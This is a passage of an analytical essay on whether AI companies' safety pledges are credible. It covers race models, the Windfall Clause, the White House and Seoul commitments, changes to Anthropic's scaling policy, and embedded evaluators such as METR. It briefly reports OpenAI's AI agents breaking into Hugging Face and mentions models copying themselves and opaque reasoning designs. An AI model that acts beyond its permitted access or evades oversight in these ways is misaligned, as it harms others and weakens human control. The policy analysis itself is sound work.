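Both firms gain. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.9 × 0.675, about 0.61, because it is much more likely to end up with a prize. The other firm's rises from 0.075 to about 0.34. The leader would do best with a larger pledge, the smallest that removes the risk entirely. Here that is about 68 percent of the prize, which would give the leader an expected payoff of 0.86.

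These pledges are far larger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. Under their brackets, a firm that earned the entire gross world product would give away only 47 percent. If a firm gave a tenth of the prize, as in the $5 trillion example, safety in this case would rise only from 0.375 to 0.41. The clause may therefore do very little to slow a race, even if it seems generous as philanthropy.

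The benefit also depends on where the money goes. If e_wc is 1, the formula returns the original enmity and the clause has no effect on safety, however much the firms pledge. The 2020 report outlines several possible recipients, including a fund that pays for the most cost-effective welfare projects and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. In the race model, the choice of recipient affects safety because firms race less hard when they would be content for the winner's money to go to that recipient.

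Bova and colleagues distinguish early clauses, which firms choose before they know who is ahead, from late ones, which they choose once every firm's capability is public. An early clause that pledges the whole prize removes the risk completely, because winning is then worth no more than losing. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formula implies that firms should accept this clause as long as e_wc is below about 0.42. With five firms the limit rises to about 0.67. Firms would then accept the clause even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away, because a race among five firms is likely to end in disaster for all of them.

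Late clauses are often even easier to agree on. In the two-firm case with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, some clause would benefit both firms if e_wc is at most 0.73. Bova and colleagues infer that early pledges are credible, since firms that learn their positions would rarely want to drop the clause. They assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs (an assurance contract), so no firm can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint.

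The exception is a leader that is already safe without the clause, because it gains nothing by sharing. This exception matters more as one firm pulls further ahead. With e = 0.8, τ = 0.5 and e_wc = 0.2, a firm would rather have no clause once its lead exceeds 0.72. At that point it could be 90 percent safe on its own, and the donations would reduce its expected payoff as much as the remaining risk would.

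### The winner's temptation

The argument that firms will stay in the clause applies only until the race ends. Each firm stays because leaving would restart the reckless competition, which might leave no one with a prize. Once a firm has won safely, that danger is over. In the example, the winner keeps 0.9 of the prize's value if it pays and all of it if it reneges, so it gains 0.1 by reneging (τ × e_wc). On a prize of $5 trillion a year, that is $500 billion a year.

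Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might renege, but their equations assume that it pays. The following extension is not in their paper. Let q be the probability, in the shared belief of all the firms, that any winner will pay. The payoffs are linear in τ, so an uncertain pledge of τ has the same effect as a certain pledge of qτ, and the winner's safety (up to a maximum of 1) becomes

$$s=\frac{\Delta\,(1-q\tau e_{wc})}{e\,(1-q\tau)}$$

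| Belief that the winner will pay (q) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 32.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.575 | 42.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 52.5% |
| 0 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

If firms are 80 percent sure of payment, the clause loses a third of its benefit, and at even odds it loses two-thirds. This harm comes before anyone has broken a promise. A winner that would have paid in full still takes the extra risks during the race, because its rivals doubted the pledge and raced harder. (The table assumes that firms doubt themselves as much as each other. If each is sure of itself and doubts only its rival, the two middle safety figures are about 0.59 and 0.49, so little depends on this.)

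A careful rival would estimate q from the winner's incentives. With no penalty, the winner gains by keeping the money, so q should be close to zero and safety close to 0.375. The 0.675 figure therefore depends almost entirely on enforcement. By the credibility condition, the expected penalty must be at least 0.1 of the prize.

The figure of 0.1 is optimistic because it holds only if the people who decide whether to pay like the chosen causes as much as the people who signed. If new shareholders put e_wc at 0.9, reneging would gain them 0.45 of the prize. This is one reason to write the clause while founders who care about the causes are in control, but also a reason not to rely on the founders' concern, since others may decide whether to pay.

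### Ways of not paying

A company could try to avoid paying by booking the windfall in a subsidiary or moving its headquarters to another country, as American companies have done to reduce their tax. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. Offshore profits escape some taxes because they are taxed only when brought home, and a contract need not have that gap. A company that paid out the windfall as dividends before meeting its obligation would probably break company law, since dividends may come only from what is left after debts. It is harder to stop a company from holding down its profits by spending heavily on itself. Tying the clause to the company's stock market value would help, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

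Selling the AI to a company that never signed is a more serious way out. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the firm would owe a share of it, and its shareholders would lose by accepting less than the full value. This holds if the firm sells at the peak. But suppose it sells early, when the technology has only a 10 percent chance of being worth $5 trillion, and gets $500 billion. In a $100 trillion economy it would owe $4 billion on the sale, less than 1 percent of the price, and the buyer would owe nothing when the windfall came. Because the share owed rises with profit, a firm has a reason to sell before the outcome is known.

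*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the clause under English law, argues that a court could do little about such a sale. If the buyer had acted in good faith, the court would not undo the deal and might only award damages. Those would depend on how likely a windfall seemed at the time of the breach, and a judge could dismiss the prospect as "remote speculation". The student's suggestions include having a panel of experts estimate the likelihood of a windfall, and promising a special class of shares instead of money, because courts more readily order a firm to hand over something unique.

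Even after the windfall arrives, ordinary damages are a weak deterrent because they aim only to put the injured party where it would have been if the firm had paid. If a firm that owes $488 billion has a 30 percent chance of escaping in court, refusing to pay costs it about $342 billion on average, plus legal fees. The damages are no larger than what the firm gains by not paying, so the pledge fails the credibility condition whenever enforcement is uncertain. The drafters can't fix this by adding a huge fine, because English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's interest. Requiring the firm to hand over security in advance is more promising.

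In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike wrote that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. That would be true only if the clause took nearly everything the firm made. Under the illustrative brackets, in a $268 trillion economy, the firm would owe about $1.7 trillion. It would still be rational for the firm to spend hundreds of billions on lawyers, which no charity could match.

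A firm of this size might also bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the firm pay the recipients' legal costs, giving recipients a stake in the company, and giving them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. The last idea is ingenious, but the recipients would depend on the firm to provide the AI while it was trying to avoid paying them. In their short paper, they concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a firm that deliberately breaks the law.

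### Taxes, investors and control of the money

Governments could tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy and perhaps better compliance, and the clause would not prevent one. They favour the clause because a few companies can adopt it without waiting for a legislature, and because a national tax would mostly benefit citizens of the country where the winning company is based. They also argue that a commitment made now would be harder to lobby away than a tax proposed after the windfall. That seems right for a new tax, but a state can collect an existing tax with its own inspectors and police, while a charity owed money under the clause has to sue. A firm that already expects to pay heavy taxes loses less by signing, particularly if the clause lets an appropriate tax replace some of what it owes.

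Investors might also prefer companies that have not signed. The 2020 report calls this a valid concern and suggests giving the recipients shares instead of cash, while letting the company sell new shares that rank ahead of theirs. This would help the company raise money but also let it shrink the recipients' portion whenever it liked, which seems a serious weakness in a pledge whose main difficulty is credibility.

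*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the proposal would mainly benefit the managers of AI firms and so concentrate power. The race model gives this some support. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers like the donations equally well, but if the winning chief executive chooses where they go, he loses nothing by donating. If the losers dislike his choices exactly as much as they dislike his profits, the winner's safety in the running example stays at 0.375 and the clause achieves nothing. If they regard his donations as no better than a disaster, the winner's safety falls to about 0.33. The losers must therefore value the causes too, and the winner must not be able to change them.

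### Existing promises that resemble the clause

The pledges most similar to the Windfall Clause are those made by rich individuals. As O'Keefe and colleagues described them in 2020, billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half their wealth, but the promise isn't binding. The Founders Pledge binds technology entrepreneurs to give a chosen percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. This pledge is much easier to believe, because the sale is a definite event with a known price and the money is due when the founder has cash in hand.

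Pledges like these do little to make a race safer, however, because they cover only the founder's own shares. A founder who owns 10 percent of a company and gives away half of that stake has pledged 5 percent of the prize. In the example, that would raise safety from 0.375 to 0.39.

Companies have made similar promises. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year. OpenAI's original profit cap is closer to the Windfall Clause because it limited how much investors could receive if the company became extremely successful. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, offered money without having promised any. It had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, and in 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for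 social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

Some American cities have windfall clauses in their contracts. When a city helps pay for a sports arena, the team's owners sometimes agree to share the proceeds if they later sell the team at a very high price. The sale is public, and the city has the lawyers and budget to pursue its share. Because the city gave a subsidy in return, it can ask a court to enforce the owners' promise as a bargain rather than a gift. A government that helped finance an AI company's data centres could ask for similar terms.

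## Reputation, and the record of past pledges

If an AI company breaks a promise to test its models carefully or to stop at a certain level of danger, nobody can sue it the way a city can sue a team's owners for keeping the city's share of a stadium's sale price. If the company keeps its promise anyway, the most likely reason is that it will need people to trust it again.

### Restraint as repeated play

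Economists analyse reputation as repeated play, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's past actions. In the earlier payoff table with the strong temptation (T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2), both firms race if they meet only once. Suppose instead that they face the choice every period, such as with each new generation of models, and that each holds back until it sees the other racing, then races from then on.

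Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one, from 0 if it ignores the future to 1 if it values both equally. If rivals take k periods to see a breach, the cheating firm gets T in each of those periods and P in every later one. A firm that keeps its pledge gets R every time. Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\frac{T(1-\delta^k)+P\,\delta^k}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta^k\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

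With payoffs of 5, 4 and 2, the right-hand side is one-third. The table also shows the effect of raising the temptation payoff to 10, as might happen when the model a firm has promised to hold back is far more valuable than any earlier one.

| Periods before rivals see a breach (k) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, T = 5 | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
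| 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

If rivals notice quickly, even a rather impatient firm holds back in the T = 5 case. But δ also has to allow for the chance that there is no next period. Suppose a patient firm has δ = 0.95 and then comes to think that the race has a 25 percent chance of ending in any given period. Its effective δ falls to 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. Before, it would have kept its pledge even if a breach took 21 periods to come out. Now restraint survives a delay of three periods and fails at four. With T = 10 it fails even at one. (This assumes that cheating doesn't help a firm to win. If it does, the condition is harder to meet.)

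Reputation is weakest near the end of a race, when the largest pledges must be kept. A clean record offers only limited reassurance, because a firm that means to cheat eventually has a reason to behave well first. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a player may imitate a more principled one for most of a long game, while a good reputation is still valuable, and then exploit it near the end.

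Even when the condition holds, restraint is not certain, because two firms will both race if each expects the other to, however patient they are.

### Who can punish a broken promise

In the model, only the rival punishes a broken pledge, and it does so by racing. Real companies also depend on staff, customers, investors and governments, though several of these groups can punish a company for keeping a pledge as easily as for breaking it.

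Staff are probably the strongest check, because a few hundred researchers are hard to replace and rivals want to hire them. Amodei relies on this when he claims that rivals adopt a responsible practice once recruits name it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for a company in the lead, though he admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field.

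Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but doubts that it reliably shows what recruits care about. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise the practice because they think they should, which would lead the rival company to overestimate how much recruits care. His larger objection is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that the "top" it has in mind is still far from adequate. Amodei gives no figures for how often rivals changed anything, and he is not a neutral source.

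Customers mostly want a capable model, and they sometimes punish a developer for caution. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biology, and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser filters. Investors may punish caution too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned prospective shareholders that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

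A government can do more damage than any of these groups. In summer 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Losing a flagship product for weeks is a much larger L than bad press. But the officials were reacting to what the models could do, and neither company had broken a promise.

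AI developers also share a reputation as an industry. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless firm would therefore bear only part of the harm it did to the industry's reputation, and other firms would bear the rest, however careful they had been.

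### Anthropic's six-week delay

A firm that wants its rivals' trust before any large pledge falls due can try to earn it with a costly signal. Let C be the commercial cost of some cautious act, V the value that a sincere firm places on the safety it gains, and B the benefit of being believed. The act separates sincere firms from insincere ones when

**C − V ≤ B < C**

An act signals sincerity if a sincere firm finds it worthwhile and an insincere one doesn't. If a delay costs $3 billion and a sincere firm values the added safety at $2 billion (both figures are invented), the signal works only if being believed is worth between $1 billion and $3 billion. If it is worth more than that, insincere firms will delay too.

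Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best recent candidate for an action that could build a developer's reputation. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Mynavi News reports that over recent months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued.

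Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half that much time. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did then. But OpenAI had lost time too, so the delay set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had to pause its own training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

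Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the sharpest criticism of the delay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's share filing of 26 October had also already disclosed a postponement of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the filing better evidence than the essay.

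The reason given in the filing weakens the signal, though. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and its intellectual property from theft. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but they are also the company's most valuable asset, so a firm that cared nothing for public safety might well delay training to protect them.

The reward may also have been too large. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, eleven days after they were listed. Tech Trenches, which noted a rise of about 7 percent that morning, warns that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock at that day's close, so no one can say how much of the gain the essay produced. If even a modest part of the gain rewarded Anthropic for looking responsible, B could exceed C, and an insincere company would have made the same announcement.

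Anthropic seems to have given up more in an earlier delay. Amodei says that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, offered them only to selected partners working on cyberdefence, and released them generally in June once its safeguards were stronger. He thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Such a delay is evidence of a company's sincerity only if the company could have avoided it. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made real sacrifices in several such choices, but believes that other considerations forced some of them, including in ways the public can't easily see.

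### Pledges to the White House

The most systematic test of AI companies' promises covers the ones they made to the US government. Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies did so that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights and report publicly on what their systems could do.

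Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Scoring 16 companies required 480 judgements.

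The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of 0 does not prove that a company broke its pledge. Only the pledge on public reporting committed companies to publishing evidence, and some have good reason to keep their security measures secret. A few had little to protect because they mostly do not develop models. The scores also can't show that the pledges changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangerous abilities without making a pledge, and the early signatories may score well because they agreed to what they were already doing.

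Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor compliance. The commitments were also narrow in scope. The July version covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, and the September version covered only models more powerful than a company's current best.

No company is known to have been penalized for a low score. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in setting three requirements for any system of accountability: outsiders can observe conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. The White House commitments met the first requirement only in part and did not meet the other two. Four academics had to build the scorecard themselves, and it appeared two years after the first companies signed.

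### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly pledged to set danger thresholds. This pledge improved on the White House list because part of it had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

About a dozen of the twenty signatories had published something by around the deadline. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. That is a respectable result for an unenforced promise, and at least some of these documents would probably not exist without it. But several signatories, including the French company Mistral, missed the deadline.

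Developers found it easier to publish on time than to publish something complete. xAI issued a draft policy in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not finish it until August. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation. It published the documentation some weeks later and said the first release had been experimental. That summer, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

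The companies that missed the deadline faced little punishment beyond the letter. The governments that hosted the summits could not fine anyone, and they did not exclude these companies from later meetings or publish an official list of them. Anyone could see whether a framework existed, so d was close to 1, but L was close to zero.

Nobody has yet tested the most important part of the pledge, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't bring below its thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may revise them, so a company that couldn't reduce a model's risks enough could raise its thresholds and still keep the promise.

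### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It would be led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had earlier criticised the Windfall Clause. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to the work over four years. This was unusually concrete for a safety pledge because it specified the share of computing power, the recipient and the period.

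The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled each year, that amount would be 5 percent of the total by 2025 and 2.5 percent by 2026. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because it did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received.

The possible breach came to light through people who left OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

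Staff did punish OpenAI in this case. It lost two of its best-known researchers, and Leike went to work for Anthropic, much as Amodei's account of hiring would predict. But investors put in $6.6 billion that October at a valuation of $157 billion, OpenAI's highest until then, so the company could withstand the loss of staff and goodwill.

The episode also shows the limits of a good checklist score. OpenAI came first in the White House study, which covered exactly this period. The study's indicators measure whether a company advances AI safety research, but not how much computing power it uses for that research.

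### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest and most mixed record of any pledge about danger. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Most people took this wording as a promise to stop.

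Anthropic kept several parts of this policy, in one case by delaying a release. In February 2025 its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion, and competitors were about to release models, but he let the tests run for nearly a week, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. The model turned out to be less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The company had also promised an executive risk council and an in-house security team. It confirmed in 2025 that it had built both, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

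The largest pledge Anthropic has kept came due in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Biologists now complain about these filters, so keeping the pledge has lost the company some business. Anthropic (2026) says the costs were reasonable.

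Other parts disappeared or shrank before they could bind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the changes:

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards |
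| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |

Some of these changes are sensible. For example, Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The timing of others is harder to defend. Anthropic loosened the insider rule about a week before it released the first model that had to meet it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's main version history did not clearly flag that it had dropped its promise about the next safety level, though a marked-up PDF discussed the change. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

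Version 3.0, of February 2026, went furthest. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever happens, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all the relevant competitors can already show strong safety measures, until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous kind in the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

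Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It adds that its danger thresholds proved much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Governments had also done less than it hoped, and some of the old requirements may be impossible for one company to meet. It cites a RAND report that says security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

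As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. When a firm judges whether its own pledge has been triggered, more demanding requirements can make it less honest about the answer.

The two researchers were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report in which the company admits high risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They came to view the change more favourably, partly because the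 new policy requires regular public Risk Reports that cover some models used only inside the company, and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather a company be honest about the limits of its commitment than make a promise it won't keep.

That last point is fair, but if informed outsiders never expected a pause, the pledge did little to reassure rivals even while it was in force. Semafor quotes a board member's explanation that Anthropic wanted flexibility rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the story, Ulysses has himself tied there because he knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them, and he must not be free to do so.

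Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had defended revisable pledges well before it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares if-then commitments to the first rough version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic does well by that standard, having published three further versions between February and the end of May 2026, according to its policy page. Frequent revision is probably the right way to learn about a new danger, but it is a poor way to bind a company, because a competitor who reads the policy today can't know which sentences will still be there when they matter.

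The penalty for version 3.0 was mostly lost trust. Some people complained that Anthropic had let them think the pause pledge was firmer than it was, and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the new version in a public list of the company's retreats. Amodei replied that the policy needed the flexibility. Nine months after the change, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. The offering might have raised more without the change, but Anthropic's finances show no penalty large enough to deter a company.

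Anthropic never breached the pause pledge. It says that it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so the pledge had not yet required a pause. A list of broken promises would therefore omit this case. Companies can be expected to prefer revising a pledge openly, with published reasons, because this harms them much less than being caught breaking one. The record also fits the credibility condition rather well, since Anthropic kept its pledges when doing so meant a week's delay or losing some customers, and withdrew the one that might have made it fall behind its rivals.

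### Escape clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote policies that they could relax in response to competitors. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow exception, in a footnote, under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third version, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic starts with lower safeguards and adds some of the stricter ones only if others do the same or it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started with high safeguards and could lower them if others fell short.

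OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

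Critics treat these escape clauses as loopholes, and Schelling's remark that a visible loophole weakens a commitment supports them. But in a repeated game, restraint lasts only because each firm will stop holding back once it sees its rival race. If a company promised to hold back whatever happened, its rivals would have nothing to fear from cheating, so it needs some kind of escape clause to make its threat to race believable.

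Under wording like Anthropic's second version, any one developer's behaviour is enough to trigger the clause. Suppose a company has five competitors, and each has a 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, in the first year and 65 percent over two years. A pledge with that clause probably won't last until it is needed, even if every company acts in good faith. Tech Trenches made the same point about Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

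The company also decides for itself whether the condition is met. A rival's safeguards are hard to judge from outside, and a firm under pressure to release a model has an incentive to judge them harshly. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps, because staff and governments can react to a retreat they know about. It would help more if someone other than OpenAI had to confirm that the competitor's system was dangerous and poorly protected. The company could also promise to restore its safeguards within a fixed time after the competitor adopts equivalent ones, much as firms in repeated games can punish a lapse for a few rounds and then return to restraint.

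## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators can compare what a company does with what it promised, instead of leaving the company to judge itself. That should raise d, the chance that others detect a breach, but the size of the increase depends on the terms of the arrangement.

### From a promise to a detected breach

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. An evaluator can check this because the promise specifies a number of days and the company should have records. The evaluator needs access to logs of when the model was ready and what staff used it for, and must find the relevant ones among thousands. If those logs show the model writing training code on day nine, the evaluator must recognise this as a breach, although the company may reply that its engineers were only testing the model. The evaluator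 must then publish the finding, and staff, customers, investors or governments must penalise the company.

That final step determines L. The four before it multiply together to give d:

$$d = P(\text{access})\times P(\text{examination})\times P(\text{recognition})\times P(\text{publication})$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four are 0.8, d is only 0.41, well below the two-thirds needed in the earlier example, where the penalty was 50 percent larger than the gain. Reaching two-thirds would take about 0.9 at every step. A company can also open all its files and still keep d at zero if it can block publication. (An unpublished finding may still be useful to the company's board, but a rival learns nothing from it.)

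A small team struggles with examination. Suppose a company commits ten separate breaches, and the evaluator has a 10 percent chance of examining each one. The evaluator misses all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so it has about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one. A company that breaks its promise only once escapes 90 percent of the time, so the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to deter it.

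A small team that samples a company's work is fairly good at exposing habits, such as skipping tests, but bad at catching a single decision. If the team has a 10 percent chance of examining a breach each month, it will find one that lasts a year 72 percent of the time. But the largest pledges concern single decisions, like releasing a model above a danger threshold, so evaluators should examine those every time and sample only the routine work. Sampling also fails if the company knows which systems the evaluators never see, because it can use those systems to break its pledge.

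### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In his September essay, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes (whether they produce AI that acts as people intend). He also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

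Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights only for evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

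The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR, the nonprofit that both companies use most, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believed they reached nothing sensitive.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that meets much of what METR proposed. Reuters reported that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as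 they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts and the evaluator may publicly challenge this |
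| Third | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also at an early stage, although Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator.

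Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the missing text. This is better than a secret redaction because readers know that text was removed and that the evaluator objected, though they still can't tell who was right.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. The exclusion of architecture is the most likely to matter for safety, because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, and METR might have trouble telling whether Anthropic had adopted one.

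### OpenAI's narrower version

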